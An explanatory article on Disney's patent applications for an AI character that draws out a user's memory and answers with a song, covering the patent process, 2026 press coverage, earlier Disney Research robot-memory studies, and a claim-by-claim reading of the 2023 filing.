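# Disney's patent application for an AI character that turns memories into songs

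## What was reported in October 2026, and what a patent application is

The Walt Disney Company has applied for a US patent on an AI character that asks a person for a favourite memory and answers with a song. Disney could run the character in a phone app or build it into a physical figure. The Disney news site LaughingPlace reported the idea on 26 October 2026 in *Disney AI Could Turn Your Memories Into Songs* (2026). By then, a Disney application with the same idea had been public since 25 April 2024, and Disney had probably already won a patent on it.

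Disney calls such a character an "artificial intelligence interactive character", or AIIC. *Disney Generative AI Patent Taps Into Users’ Memories*, The Daily Upside's report on the 2024 publication, quotes the filing's definition, under which people should perceive the character "as a unique individual with its own personality". The character can be a figure on a screen or a machine, so the term covers an app, a toy or a robot.

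LaughingPlace gave an Audio-Animatronic, one of Disney's robotic figures that move in sync with sound, as its example of a physical body for the character that turns memories into songs. Inside the Magic's *AI-Generated Characters Coming Soon to Your Favorite Disney Theme Park* mentions a recent animatronic, Rummy, in a pirate-themed bar at the Magic Kingdom in Florida.

The site Patentlyze also drew attention to the filing in October. It summarises new patent filings by 17 large technology companies, including Disney, in plain English, and does so quickly. The US Patent and Trademark Office published a Microsoft application on 29 October 2026, and Patentlyze's summary, *Microsoft Files Patent to Rewrite What Speakers Say in Live Video* (2026), was online early the next morning. The page, which is typical of the site, has a drawing, an extract from the legal text with a one-sentence "translation",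 and a note on the application's status at the time.

Identifying the Disney document that the October coverage referred to is harder than it sounds, and the answer depends on how the patent office handles a filing.

### From filing to grant

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited period, normally 20 years from filing. To get one, a company files an application with a description of the invention, usually some drawings, and a set of numbered sentences called claims. The filing date matters because US law now favours the first inventor to file. If a company waits until its product is finished, a competitor may file first.

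The patent office keeps a new application confidential at first and normally publishes it about 18 months after its earliest filing date, without anyone having to approve the invention. Microsoft filed its live-video application on 29 April 2025, and the office published it exactly 18 months later. The application behind the Inside the Magic story is for projecting animated faces onto a figure's moving surface. Disney filed it on 1 March 2024, and the office published it on 4 September 2025, the first Thursday after the 18 months had passed.

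*AI Generated Creative Content Based on Shared Memories* (Kennedy, Fidaleo and colleagues, 2024) is the memory-and-song application. It lists seven inventors and covers the making of songs and other creative work. Disney filed it on 9 March 2023, and the patent office published it on 25 April 2024, only thirteen and a half months later. The most likely explanation for the short wait is that Disney had filed a provisional application in about October 2022, though it could also have asked for early publication. A provisional is a low-cost initial filing that secures a date and gives the applicant a year to file in full. A companion application, *Emotionally Responsive Artificial Intelligence Interactive Character* (Fidaleo, Kennedy and Barron, 2024), has the same filing and publication dates and covers the character's conversation more generally.

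Examination follows a separate schedule. A patent examiner searches older patents and publications and checks, among other things, whether the invention is of a kind the law protects, is new, and would not have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. The examiner then sends the applicant a written decision called an Office action. The first one is often a rejection. Patentlyze describes Microsoft's first rejection as routine and says that amendments usually follow. The applicant can argue, narrow the claims or do both, and the exchange may take several rounds before the office allows the application or the applicant gives up.

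The examiner of Microsoft's application had raised objections by 29 July 2026, three months before the public could read it. Disney waited much longer for a response to its memory-and-song application. Prosecution Insights' *AI Generated Creative Content Based on Shared Memories*, a page that tracks the case, dates the first, non-final rejection to 14 November 2025, more than 18 months after publication. The whole process commonly takes years. Disney applied on 30 April 2024 for a patent on training AI characters to speak in character and received it on 10 November 2026, according to Nebula's *Disney patents method for training AI characters to speak in character*, a page in an online patent tracker.

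The claims are the part with legal force. The description can discuss toys, apps and theme parks, but a patent's owner can stop others only from doing what a claim covers, and a product falls under a claim only if it has everything the claim lists. Disney filed 20 claims in March 2023, and the last ten restate the first ten as a method. Claim 1 covers a system that produces a "creative composition" from a user's memory, without mentioning songs. Claim 6 narrows the composition to music or choreography, and claim 7 to a poem or lyrics. Claim 8 adds that a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can write new text, produces the poem or lyrics.

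Claim 1 is therefore the broadest of these, but it requires a store of the character's own memories, which the system matches against the user's. An app that turned someone's holiday story into lyrics without using a character's memories would fall outside claim 1 as Disney first wrote it. Applicants often rewrite claims to get past an examiner, so the claims in a published application may change before any patent is granted.

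### Which document the October coverage meant

The October 2026 reports could be about the 2024 publication, noticed late; a continuation of the 2023 application; or a separate new application on the same theme. A continuation is a later filing that reuses an earlier application's description and keeps its filing date, but has its own claims. The applicant has to file it while the earlier application is still pending, so companies often do so shortly before that application is granted.

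The weakest of these explanations is that the 2024 publication was noticed late. The Daily Upside had already covered it, and a site that posts summaries a day after publication has little reason to pick up a document that is two and a half years old, though it might if it needed material on a slow day. Nebula lists a much newer Disney application, US 2026/0330272, published on Thursday 22 October 2026, under the headline "Disney patents AI characters that create art from shared memories". LaughingPlace ran its story the following Monday.

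The same list has an entry from six weeks earlier with almost the same headline, "Disney patents AI character that creates art from your shared memories", for a granted patent, US 12,731,056, dated 8 September 2026. Nebula bases its summaries on each filing's abstract and first claim, so the two documents probably have similar abstracts and first claims. The wording also matches the title of the 2023 application much more closely than it matches the companion application's title. The simplest explanation is that Disney overcame the November 2025 rejection, received its patent in September, and had filed a continuation before the grant. The patent office counts the 18 months before publication from the original filing date, so it publishes a continuation of such an old application within months, which fits the 22 October date well.

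The timing would also be consistent with a separate application. If it relied on no earlier date, Disney would have filed it in about April 2025, as Microsoft did with the live-video application published a week later. Disney is still filing applications in this area, so a new invention about characters, memories and art is plausible. Disney Food Blog's *3 New Patents That Could Change Disney Rides Forever* (2026), from early September, describes a Disney application for Animatronics that would hold unscripted conversations by combining a character's "memory bank" with large language models.

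Still, the October publication is most likely a continuation. The only evidence is two headlines and some dates, which suggest this but don't prove it. The publication's front page would settle the question, because the patent office prints the number of any earlier application being continued there.

If the application reported in October 2026 is a continuation, it describes the same system as the text published in April 2024, and only the claims differ, because a continuation cannot add new material to the description. If Disney filed a separate application, it may describe changes to the system that the earlier text lacks.

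### An application is not a patent

Much of the coverage of Disney's filings doesn't clearly distinguish patent applications from granted patents. Nebula puts "Disney patents" over both the September grant and the October application. Disney Food Blog reported that a Disney patent on warning guests about ride features they dislike "was granted on August 20th, 2026". That day was a Thursday, and the US office issues patents on Tuesdays and publishes applications on Thursdays, so the application was almost certainly published that day rather than granted.

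The document number is a more direct way to tell an application from a patent. A US application's number includes the year of publication and ends in A1, as in US 2026/0330272 A1. A patent's number is a plain serial number followed by B1 or B2, as in US 12,731,056 B2.

Young (2026), in *Disney patents AI that lets costumed characters talk to guests*, reported on 4 November that Disney had received a patent that week, so the headline is accurate. The patent is on costumes with microphones, cameras and a large language model, which would let characters talk to park guests in real time. It is probably the patent that Nebula dates to Tuesday 3 November and describes as letting actors speak in a character's voice.

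Disney cannot sue anyone for infringement based on an application alone, and the claims may be narrowed or removed before any patent is granted. Inside the Magic went further than most outlets by putting "Coming Soon" over its story on the projected faces, although Disney had only filed an application and the patent office had published it on schedule.

Even a granted patent is weak evidence that a product will follow. The Star's *A glimpse into Disneyland's future?* (2022) reported that Disney received a patent in December 2021 for a "Virtual World Simulator", which would project moving 3D images onto real objects for individual park visitors. Disney officials said they had no immediate plans to use it.

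Companies have sensible reasons to file patent applications on things they may never build. They compete to file first, so they have reason to apply at the prototype stage, before anyone knows which projects will survive. In many countries, showing an invention in public before filing can also destroy the right to a patent, a particular problem for a business that tests ideas on paying guests. A patent application costs little compared with a theme-park attraction. A patent on an abandoned project can still block a competitor or bring in licence fees, and examiners can cite even a failed application, once it is published, against anyone who later tries to patent the same idea.

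A continuation is slightly stronger evidence of a company's interest than a first filing, because the company has to decide, years later, that the subject is worth more fees. If Disney did file one in 2026, it wanted the option of making more patent claims on characters that make art from memories, but that doesn't mean it planned to put one in a park.

### Timeline

- **9 March 2023:** Disney files the memory-and-song application (18/119,737) and its companion on emotionally responsive characters (18/119,716).
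- **25 April 2024:** The patent office publishes both applications.
- **14 November 2025:** A patent examiner rejects the memory-and-song application in a first, non-final Office action.
- **8 September 2026:** Disney receives patent US 12,731,056 on an AI character that creates art from shared memories, probably the outcome of the 2023 application.
- **22 October 2026:** The office publishes Disney application US 2026/0330272 on the same subject, probably a continuation.
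- **26 October 2026:** LaughingPlace reports that Disney AI could turn memories into songs.
- **3 November 2026:** Disney receives a patent on technology that lets actors speak in a character's voice.
- **10 November 2026:** Disney receives a patent on training AI characters to speak in character.

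## Before 2023: Disney characters that talk and remember

Disney spent years working on characters that hold conversations before it filed the 2023 application. Disney Research ran the most relevant studies between 2016 and 2018, mostly in Pittsburgh. It tested whether people like a robot that remembers them, and looked for cheap ways to give a robot enough to say. In December 2016, Disney also applied for a patent on a more ambitious design, in which one character could follow a user from a phone to a toy to a robot.

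### Children and a robot that remembered them

In *Persistent Memory in Repeated Child-Robot Conversations* (2017), Leite, Pereira and Lehman had 67 children aged 4 to 10 talk to a robot called PIPER four times during an hour of play. Between conversations, the children made up a superhero story, played a voice-controlled video game with a second robot, and helped on-screen characters solve problems. PIPER stood in a corridor that the children passed through and asked about what they had just done.

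PIPER had a head, a torso and two arms. A hidden operator moved it and chose the menu option closest to what the child had said. Software then picked the reply. The study therefore tested how children react to a robot's memory, not whether a machine in 2017 could understand a four-year-old's speech.

Each child met one of three versions:

- **No memory:** PIPER greeted the child as if for the first time and asked, "What activity did you just do?"
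- **Memory:** PIPER said "you're back!", already knew which activity the child had gone to, and asked whether it was fun.
- **Memory and opinions:** PIPER also offered views before the child did. It matched them to ratings that the child had filled in elsewhere, so it praised a game the child had liked. In the last conversation it guessed the child's favourite activity ("I bet it was storytelling!").

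Blooloop's *Disney studies uncover educational advantages of robot-child interaction*, a press report from the time, says that younger children most enjoyed the version that showed no memory, while older children preferred the one that remembered. The detailed results are less clear-cut. The children rated how much they liked PIPER on a five-point scale after the first and last conversations, and at the end gave a sticker to the robot they thought was smartest.

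| Version | Liking, ages 4–6 (first → last) | Liking, ages 7–10 (first → last) | "Smartest" stickers for PIPER, all ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 4.14 → 4.64 | 4.54 → 4.62 | 9 of 22 |
| Memory | 4.39 → 4.31 | 4.25 → 4.58 | 13 of 22 |
| Memory and opinions | 4.82 → 4.64 | 3.91 → 4.46 | 16 of 22 |

Younger children's liking for PIPER rose only in the version without memory, and older children's rose most in the version with memory and opinions. But in both age groups, the biggest rise was in the version with the lowest starting score. The first conversation was the same for everyone apart from the goodbye, so the starting differences were probably chance, and some of the later rise may be scores returning towards the average. By the end, older children liked the version without memory at least as much as the others.

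The sticker results give memory more support, though not a lot. Leite and colleagues report the difference in "smartest" stickers as statistically significant, but their figure (a chi-square of 5.24 with two degrees of freedom) gives a p-value of about 0.07 in the standard test, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Nine of the 11 older children who met the version with memory and opinions chose PIPER as their favourite robot, compared with four of 11 in the no-memory group. Among the younger children, PIPER did best in the plain memory version, with seven of 11, which doesn't fit the headline finding.

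The researchers also looked for smiles and other signs of pleasure at the moments where the versions differed. Signs of pleasure became rarer as the novelty wore off, falling from 48% of those moments in the second conversation to 24% in the fourth. Among younger children, they held fairly steady without memory and dropped quickly with it, while older children showed roughly the reverse. In the last conversation, which included the guess about the favourite activity, children showed pleasure at 36% of the moments with the opinionated PIPER, 16% with the plain memory version and 21% with no memory. Only the difference between the opinionated and plain memory versions was statistically significant, but children in both age groups showed pleasure more often with the opinionated version than they had in the previous conversation, and the increase was larger among younger children.

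Leite and colleagues call the study preliminary. They conclude that small signs of familiarity, such as "you're back!", mattered only to older children, while a personal observation based on several earlier facts worked across the age range. A song about a child's own memory would be closer to the personal observation, so the finding that younger children preferred a forgetful robot may not apply to such a song.

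### When the robot knows too much

PIPER's guess used ratings that the children had given out of its sight, so a child might well have wondered how it knew. *The Robot Who Knew Too Much* (Leite and Lehman, 2016) had already tested that situation in a pilot study of 28 children, also aged 4 to 10. Each child secretly picked two of five superhero cards and shut them in a treasure chest while the experimenter looked away. Radio tags hidden in the cards let the software behind a robot called Jimmy identify the choice.

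The child then carried the chest to Jimmy and talked about a story they had made up earlier with two other characters. Jimmy then told half of the children a story about the characters they had just mentioned, and told the rest a story about the two in the chest.

Most children in the second group looked straight at the chest to check that it was closed. Accompanying adults, mostly parents, rated each child's reaction from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive) without knowing the purpose of the experiment. Children aged 7 to 10 averaged 4.60 when Jimmy used the characters they had mentioned and 3.29 when it used the secret ones. The younger children's averages hardly differed, at 3.88 and 3.80. Only girls reacted worse to the secret characters, but the groups were too small to separate the effects of age and gender.

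Children also rated Jimmy as a worse storyteller when it used their secret, but how much they liked it and wanted to play with it again did not differ significantly. Leite and Lehman deliberately chose a trivial secret and left open what would happen if a robot revealed something the child cared about. The 2023 application avoids this problem for the memory itself, because the user volunteers it.

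### Crowd workers as scriptwriters

The researchers scripted PIPER's conversations around three activities. Scripting is manageable for an hour of play, but someone who talks to a character every week will soon hear the same lines again, and writing new ones is expensive.

*Semi-situated Learning of Verbal and Nonverbal Content for Repeated Human-Robot Interaction* (Leite, Pereira and colleagues, 2016) proposed a "persistent interactive personality", or PIP, to get around this. PIP is software that commissions a character's dialogue from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. The first test used a robot head that hosted a film trivia game.

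The researchers began with a map of the game's stages, such as greeting a player or responding to an answer, and a list of facts that should affect the wording, such as whether the player had played before. For each combination of stage and facts, the software produced a short story about Martin, who runs a trivia booth. The story stopped where Martin had to speak, and a worker supplied his line. In one story, a player who has answered most questions correctly gets the next one wrong, and Martin has to respond.

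Ten workers each wrote one line for each story. The software split the ten lines into two batches, and three new workers per batch rated each line from 1 to 5 or marked it as nonsensical. Every batch contained a planted nonsense line, and the software ignored the ratings of anyone who missed it. A line passed if at most one rater marked it as nonsensical and its average score was above 2. Ten more workers then marked the word to stress and chose an emotion for the robot's face from a list that included smug, bored and concerned.

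The workers wrote 680 lines at 20 cents each, so the writing alone cost $136. The filter removed 48 lines, although Leite and colleagues later judged only 17 of those unusable. They added 84 lines of their own, mostly instructions, bringing the total to 716. In an office, 41 people played the game an average of 8.4 times each, and another 160 people played at two public events. Frequent players heard some lines more than once, but nobody heard the same conversation twice. Players answered by putting a card on a tray, so the robot did not have to understand speech.

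A few bad lines got through. One worker wrote "Attention everyone, that is the man to beat", which suited the story but not a female player, and the software had no record of players' gender. Other lines included the false claim that players could play only once or twice.

In *Learning and Reusing Dialog for Repeated Interactions with a Situated Social Agent* (2017), Kennedy, Leite and colleagues extended the method to spoken small talk with a robot called Kevin. When Kevin had no reply, it said "Oops, gotta go!" and the software ordered five possible replies from crowd workers overnight. Kevin could also reuse lines it had heard from users. Over 12 days, 22 people in an office had 486 conversations with it. On the first day every conversation broke down, and on the last day 82% did. Large language models have since made this kind of chat routine.

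Kennedy and colleagues give an example of the reuse. On Monday, a user tells Kevin about the weekend: "Went to the movies with friends." On Wednesday, someone asks Kevin about the previous evening, and Kevin answers, "Went to the movies with friends." Crowd workers checked whether borrowed lines made sense in the conversation, but the software did not record what Kevin had supposedly done, so nothing kept his answers consistent from one week to the next.

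The next version gave the robot a record of its conversations with each user. In *Challenges in Exploiting Conversational Memory in Human-Agent Interaction* (2018), Campos, Kennedy and Lehman tested it with 28 adults in 474 conversations over 14 days. The robot steered towards language from its earlier chats with the same person in one group, and away from it in the other. The groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were, how competent they found the robot, or even how repetitive they thought it was.

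This was a weak test of memory because the robot often couldn't do what the researchers intended. It prioritized making sense, it had no shared history at first, and users changed the subject. In the first two weeks, the robot that was meant to revisit the past did so less than half the time. Campos and colleagues also concluded that a robot has to make it obvious that it remembers, since a user who hears an old topic may assume the robot can't talk about anything else.

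*Back to School*, a later study outside Disney, supports this. In it, 113 children practised maths with a robot tutor before and after a nine-month break. References to things the children had told the robot helped sustain the relationship, but only if the children noticed them, and a song built around someone's own memory would be hard to miss.

James Kennedy of Disney Research, who led the Kevin study and co-wrote the 2018 one, is probably the James R. Kennedy listed as first inventor on the 2023 patent application for the song idea.

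### One character on many devices

Disney's patent on what it calls "character-as-a-service" covers much more than the experiments did. *Modeling characters that interact with users* (Abrams and Haseltine, 2022) describes a "character engine" that could run on remote servers and connect to phones, game consoles, toys, robots and walk-around characters. Disney filed the application on 8 December 2016. The patent office published it in June 2018 and granted it as US 11,455,549 on 27 September 2022. The inventors complained that when existing characters reply with recordings, children quickly realise they are not talking to the "real" one.

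When a child speaks to a toy, the engine turns the sound into words. If the device has a camera, the engine can analyse faces and gestures too. It then infers the "user intent", meaning what the child is trying to do. A rising pitch at the end of a sentence suggests a question, and a gesture might suggest that the child wants emotional support. Next the engine identifies the subject area, such as homework, sports or storytelling.

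The intent and the subject area determine which machine-learning programs the engine runs. If the programs' answers conflict, the engine can weigh them by confidence and past performance. One program may infer the reasons for a user's behaviour. If a child looks uncertain, for instance, that program evaluates whether the child misunderstood the last reply or can't decide what to do next.

The engine then applies the character's personality, which it stores as a set of numbers. The inventors' example has eight dimensions: optimism, love, submission, awe, disapproval, remorse, contempt and aggressiveness. A cartoon villain would score high on contempt and low on love. The engine can use one set to choose what the character says and another to choose how the character says it. The first claim in the published application required only one set (Abrams and Haseltine, 2018). The granted claim requires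 two different sets, so it would not cover a competitor's system that uses only one.

The character stays consistent because the same engine and personality settings can serve every device. Only the last step differs, so a robot might nod where a chat app would show text. With the user's permission, the engine also keeps a history of their encounters with the character, so a conversation on a phone can affect a later one with a toy. Abrams and Haseltine suggest the engine could also draw on purchases, locations, social media activity and theme-park rides. PIPER's memory, by comparison, covered one hour of play.

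### What was still missing

None of these systems matched a user's memory with one from the character's own past. PIPER's opinions were copies of the child's ratings, and Kevin's trip to the cinema was somebody else's experience. The character-as-a-service design came closest, because its engine could draw on a character's experiences from a film script, and the inventors' list of situations includes a user who wants to share a story. But the inventors don't describe comparing the user's story with something that happened to the character. The 2023 application uses a "memory graph" to make that comparison.

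The experimental robots also had little ability to compose anything. The researchers had prepared ten versions of Jimmy's story about the secret superheroes, one for every possible pair of characters, though it sounded as if Jimmy had made it up for the child. PIP and Kevin chose from lines that people had written or spoken. Abrams and Haseltine wanted replies that weren't limited to a fixed script, but the replies they proposed were conversation, gestures and facial expressions. They describe no method for writing a poem or a song, a task that the 2023 application gives to a large language model.

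## March 2023: how the system would turn a memory into a song

In the 2023 application, Kennedy and colleagues put the whole process into claim 1, in which software takes six steps:

1. It uses the character to draw a memory out of the user. The inventors call this a "reminiscence".
2. A trained machine-learning model predicts one or more "memory features" of the reminiscence, such as a person, a place, an activity or a feeling.
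3. The software finds features in the character's stored memories that correspond to the user's.
4. It uses the user's features to set a "mood modifier", which fixes the emotional tone of a creative composition.
5. It produces the composition from the mood modifier and the character's matching features.
6. It provides the composition to the character.

None of the 20 claims Disney originally filed contains the word "song", and music and the large language model appear only in the narrower claims.

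In an invented example, a character in a theme park asks a woman for her favourite memory, and she says, "Every summer my grandfather took me fishing on the lake."

### Getting the memory

The character can open with a question as simple as "What is your favorite memory?", which The Daily Upside quotes from the filing. Claim 1 requires the character to be involved, so an app that let people paste in a diary entry without a character asking for it would arguably fall outside the claim.

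Under claim 1, the user could type the memory instead of speaking it. Claim 3 adds the requirement that the reminiscence include "an utterance by the user", and when a narrower claim adds a requirement, courts normally assume that the broader claim lacks it.

According to The Daily Upside, a reminiscence includes the emotional state that goes with a memory as well as the events. The system can also draw context from a history of the user's earlier encounters with the character. If the woman had mentioned on a previous visit that her grandfather died last spring, the same sentence about fishing should lead to a different song.

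Claim 1 doesn't require such a history. A character that met the woman once and then forgot her would still fit the claim. This kind of memory differs from PIPER's because the user supplies it, and the character needs memories of its own to respond.

### Turning a story into features

"Predict" here has its machine-learning meaning, which is that the model estimates which labels fit the input. Some labels, such as "fishing" and "summer", are almost explicit in the woman's sentence. Others require a small inference, such as "family elder" from "grandfather" and "water" from "lake". A feeling such as happiness would be a bigger guess, since she never said she enjoyed herself.

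More general labels make a match more likely, but they drop the details that make the memory hers. "Grandfather" matches only a character who had one, while "family elder" also matches a character raised by a grandmother. A model that reduced every story to "family" and "happy" would find a match for almost anyone, so the match would mean very little.

Developers usually build a model of this kind by collecting many stories, having people label them, and adjusting the model until its labels match theirs. Claim 1 requires a trained model but doesn't name a type. The patent office classified the application from Kennedy and colleagues mainly under probabilistic graphical models, which represent how likely things are to occur together. Such a model might learn that a grandfather and a lake make fishing more likely than skiing. The classification is only weak evidence of what Disney had in mind,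 because claim 1 would cover other kinds of model too.

A large language model would be the obvious choice for this job today, but the application claims one only for writing poems and lyrics. This may be because Disney filed it five days before OpenAI released GPT-4.

### The character's own memories

The character can answer with a memory only if somebody has given it one. Under claim 2, the memories can be "human generated", "synthesized" or a mixture. These options cover nearly every possibility, so claim 2 hardly narrows claim 1, but the choice between them would matter a good deal to Disney.

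Writers could take a character's memories from its films and add others that fit, but the character would need a lot of them. If each stored memory had a 1% chance of being a good match for what a user says, independently of the rest, a character with 10 memories would have a good match about 10% of the time, one with 100 memories about 63% of the time, and one with 300 about 95% of the time. Writers could feasibly produce 300 memories for one character, but doing the same for a large cast, in every language Disney uses, would be a much bigger job, and software could do most of it.

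Synthesised memories can contradict what fans already know about a famous character. A memory of a happy childhood with both parents, for example, would be wrong for many Disney heroes. Kevin, the office robot, could borrow a user's memory of a trip to the cinema because Kevin has no well-known past.

Claim 1 doesn't specify the format of the store, so it could be an ordinary table. Claim 9 narrows it to a memory graph, in which the points are features and the links between them are relations. The Daily Upside gives "enjoys", "loves" and "dislikes" as examples of relations the system may record between a user and other people or things. Under claim 10, the software arranges the user's features in a graph with the same structure as the character's, so the same relations could appear in both.

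Claim 9 specifies "one of an undirected cyclic graph or an acyclic graph". Links in an undirected graph have no direction. A cyclic graph contains at least one ring, such as the one formed when grandmother, boat and lake are each linked to the other two. An acyclic graph, like the arrangement of folders on a computer, has no rings.

Claim 9 does not cover the remaining kind of graph, one whose arrows run in a ring. But "loves" is naturally an arrow from one person to another, so if a grandmother loves the character and the character loves her back, the two arrows make a ring. A store that recorded their affection this way would fall outside claim 9, though claim 1 could still cover it. An undirected link would avoid the ring but couldn't show who loves whom.

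### Finding a match

The claims name no formula for deciding that one memory corresponds to another. The calculation here is therefore an illustration, using one standard measure, the Jaccard index. It divides the number of features that two memories share by the number of distinct features in both of them together:

score = shared features ÷ all distinct features

The model has given the woman's memory four features: family elder, water, fishing and summer. The character has three memories.

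| Character's memory | Features | Shared | Distinct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | family elder, water, boat, summer | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| B | friends, snow, dancing | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| C | water, storm, fear | 1 | 6 | 0.17 |

The software would pick A, perhaps a summer the character spent on its grandmother's boat.

Counting shared features would give the same order here, but it would favour long, rambling memories. A memory with 12 features, including all four of the woman's, would beat A by four to three, although most of it had nothing to do with her. The Jaccard index gives that memory 4 ÷ 12, or 0.33, which is lower than A's score.

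Both methods treat "boat" and "fishing" as having nothing in common. Software can instead turn each feature into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that related ideas lie close together, and then measure the distance between the embeddings. Claim 1 would cover that too, since it requires only that the features correspond.

It also doesn't require the software to choose a whole memory. Read literally, it requires the software to identify one or more of the character's features, and "water" belongs to both A and C. A system that matched feature by feature could mix the two and produce a song about a summer on the boat that includes a storm that never happened. Scoring whole memories, as in the table, avoids this mixing.

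The links in the graphs matter for a similar reason. If the character hated those trips on the boat, Memory A would still have the same four features and the same score of 0.60, and the character would answer a happy memory with a miserable one. Comparing the links as well as the points would reveal the mismatch, because the woman enjoys the water and the character dislikes it. Claim 10 requires the matching to use the user's graph, but it assigns no weight to the links and gives no rule for comparing them.

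The match depends on the model correctly identifying what the story is about. Suppose the woman adds, laughing, that she once fell in and was terrified, and the model returns water, fishing and fear but misses the grandfather and the summer. Memory A now shares one feature out of six and drops to 0.17, while memory C shares two out of four and rises to 0.50, so the character would sing to her about a storm.

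If the software misreads the memory and gets the song's subject wrong, it would probably get the mood wrong too, because it sets both from the same features. No later step in claim 1 lets the user correct the misreading.

### Setting the mood

The mood modifier could be, for example, a label such as "wistful", or a pair of numbers, one for how pleasant the song should feel and one for how energetic. A person or a program composing the song could use those numbers to choose a tempo, key and instruments. Claim 1 requires only that the software determine the modifier from at least one of the user's memory features. For the woman's four features, "warm and unhurried" would be a reasonable guess.

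Claim 3 adds a requirement that the software take account of prosody, meaning the pitch, pace, loudness and rhythm of the user's speech. If the woman talks quickly and her voice rises, the song might be cheerful, but if she tells the same story in the same words slowly and quietly, the software might make it wistful. The second of the two classification codes on the application from Kennedy and colleagues fits this claim, as it covers the analysis of speech to estimate a speaker's emotional state.

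A person's words and voice can suggest different emotions. People laugh when they describe a disaster, and many describe their happiest day in a flat voice because they feel self-conscious in front of a robot. Claim 3 doesn't specify which should count for more. It also depends on software being able to read emotion from a voice, which The Daily Upside doubted.

Claim 1 doesn't require the character's own memory to affect the song's mood. This makes sense if the aim is to respond to the user, but it can produce odd combinations. If the only good match for a user's happy holiday is the character's memory of a shipwreck, the steps in the claim lead to a cheerful song about a shipwreck. A sensible product would check for such mismatches, and the "dislikes" links would help.

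### Whose memory is in the song?

Under claim 1, the software produces the composition "based on the mood modifier" and the character's matching features. The user's memory sets the tone and determines which of the character's memories the software uses, but the claim does not require any of the user's own details to appear in the result. The headline *Disney AI Could Turn Your Memories Into Songs* suggests a more direct process, in which the user's holiday or wedding ends up in the lyrics.

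In the example, the ingredients are a warm, unhurried mood and the features of memory A. A song written from those might begin:

*My grandma's boat was old and blue,*
*and summer took its time there too.*

On this reading, the woman would hear a song about the character's childhood, which resembles her own, with no mention of a grandfather or fishing. The phrase "Shared Memories" in the application's title fits this reading if "shared" means that the user and the character have something in common.

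An even stricter reading of claim 1 excludes the boat. The claim has the software use the character's features that correspond to the user's. If the features must match exactly, only family elder, water and summer remain, and a song about those could belong to either the user or the character.

The claim does not forbid the user's details, however. It covers a system "comprising" the listed parts and steps, and in US patent law that word means that a product can have others as well. Disney could add the grandfather and the fishing rod and still be within claim 1:

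*You held the rod, I held the oar,*
*and someone old waved from the shore.*

The Daily Upside expected customised music or video "based on a person's memories or experiences", which is compatible with both versions of the song.

The indirect version has practical advantages. A user may tell the character something obscene, or something private about another person, and a song made from the character's own memories need not repeat it. Disney could also approve those memories in advance. People often respond to a friend's story with a similar one of their own, so a character that does the same may seem more like an individual than one that repeats the user's story in rhyme.

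In conversation, someone who has just described a late grandfather may not want to hear about the other person's grandmother. The song could feel like sympathy or like a change of subject, depending on how close the match is and how well the mood fits, which are the two things the claims define least.

### From composition to performance

Claim 1 ends when the software provides the composition to the character, before any performance. Claim 4 adds that the software makes the character perform it. This division could help Disney in a dispute if a competitor's server composed the songs but another company's toy sang them. The server's owner could not avoid claim 1 simply because its software did not control the singing.

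Claim 5 builds on claim 4 and allows the performer to be "a digital character or a machine". This covers apps and robots as well as the augmented or virtual reality characters that The Daily Upside mentions.

Claim 6 covers either music or choreography, so it would include a robot that answered a memory with a silent dance. Claim 7, which covers poems and lyrics, depends directly on claim 1 rather than claim 6, so none of the claims specifically requires a song with both words and a tune. A song would fall under both claims, while a spoken poem would fall under claim 7 and an instrumental piece under claim 6.

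Claim 8 has a large language model write the words, but does not specify what instructions the model would receive. The simplest approach would be to send it the mood, the matching features and a few rules about length and rhyme. For the woman at the lake, the instruction might ask for eight warm, unhurried lines about a childhood summer on a grandmother's boat, in words a seven-year-old would know. The model would also add details of its own, such as the colour of the boat in the lyrics above, and the claim does not require it to check them against the character's memories.

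Unlike Abrams and Haseltine's patent, the application's claims have very little to do with the character's personality. Claim 1 distinguishes characters only by what they remember, so a villain and a princess with the same three memories could receive the same song.

### The companion application: the same matching in conversation

The companion application, by Fidaleo and colleagues, uses the same first stages as the song application, and its three inventors are all among the song application's seven. A trained model predicts the features of what a user has communicated, and the software finds corresponding features among the character's memories. The software then outputs an "interactive communication", meaning the character's reply.

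The companion's claim 5 lists speech, a gesture, a facial expression or a posture as possible replies for a character on a screen. The woman's story about the lake would again lead to memory A, but the character might smile and say, "My grandmother had a boat. She never once let me steer." It could also lean forward and look interested. The character does not need to ask for a memory first, because the companion's claim 1 starts with any communication from the user.

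| | Song application | Companion application |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with | A memory that the character draws out | Any communication from the user |
| Role of the user's features | Find the match and set the mood | Find the match and help determine the reply |
| Mood modifier in claim 1 | Yes | No |
| Output | A creative composition | A reply, such as speech or a gesture |
| Large language model in a narrower claim | Writes the poem or lyrics | Proposes replies for the software to evaluate |

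The companion application uses the user's features more directly. In its claim 1, the software determines the reply using both the user's features and the character's matching ones. In the song claims from Kennedy and colleagues, the user's features help to find the match and set the mood, but the step that produces the composition does not list them. The two applications were filed on the same day by overlapping teams and share much of their wording, so this difference is some evidence that the inventors meant the song to come from the character's memories, though it could also be an accident of drafting.

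The two applications also use a large language model differently. In claim 3 of the companion application, the software evaluates at least one candidate reply from the model before the character responds. Disney Research's trivia robot used a similar method, but crowd workers wrote and rated its lines. Claim 8 of the song application has no such check on the lyrics, although a bad line is probably harder to overlook in a song than in small talk.

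The song application explicitly includes a mechanism for mood. The companion filing has "Emotionally Responsive" in its title, but its claim 1 includes no mood modifier, and it lacks the classification code for emotion in speech.

### What the claims leave open

The biggest gap in the application is the music. In a passage that The Daily Upside quotes, the inventors complain that AI-generated music had "only crude ability to mimic traditionally composed music" and could put listeners off. The claims specify where the song's subject and mood come from, and claim 8 specifies what writes the words, but none of them gives a method for writing a better melody. The tune could come from a generative music model or from a library of melodies that people composed in advance and sorted by mood. Neither classification code on the application from Kennedy and colleagues is for automatic composition.

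This suggests a different answer to the complaint about AI music. People may forgive an ordinary tune if it seems to be about them. That is plausible, since families tolerate bad singing at birthdays, but it is an assumption about listeners that the patent claims don't test.

The claims and the abstract also give no source for the training data. The system would have to be trained on personal memories to recognise features in them, and on recordings of people speaking in different moods to infer mood from prosody. For a Disney character, many of those people should be children, who tell stories in a different order from adults and leave out much of the context.

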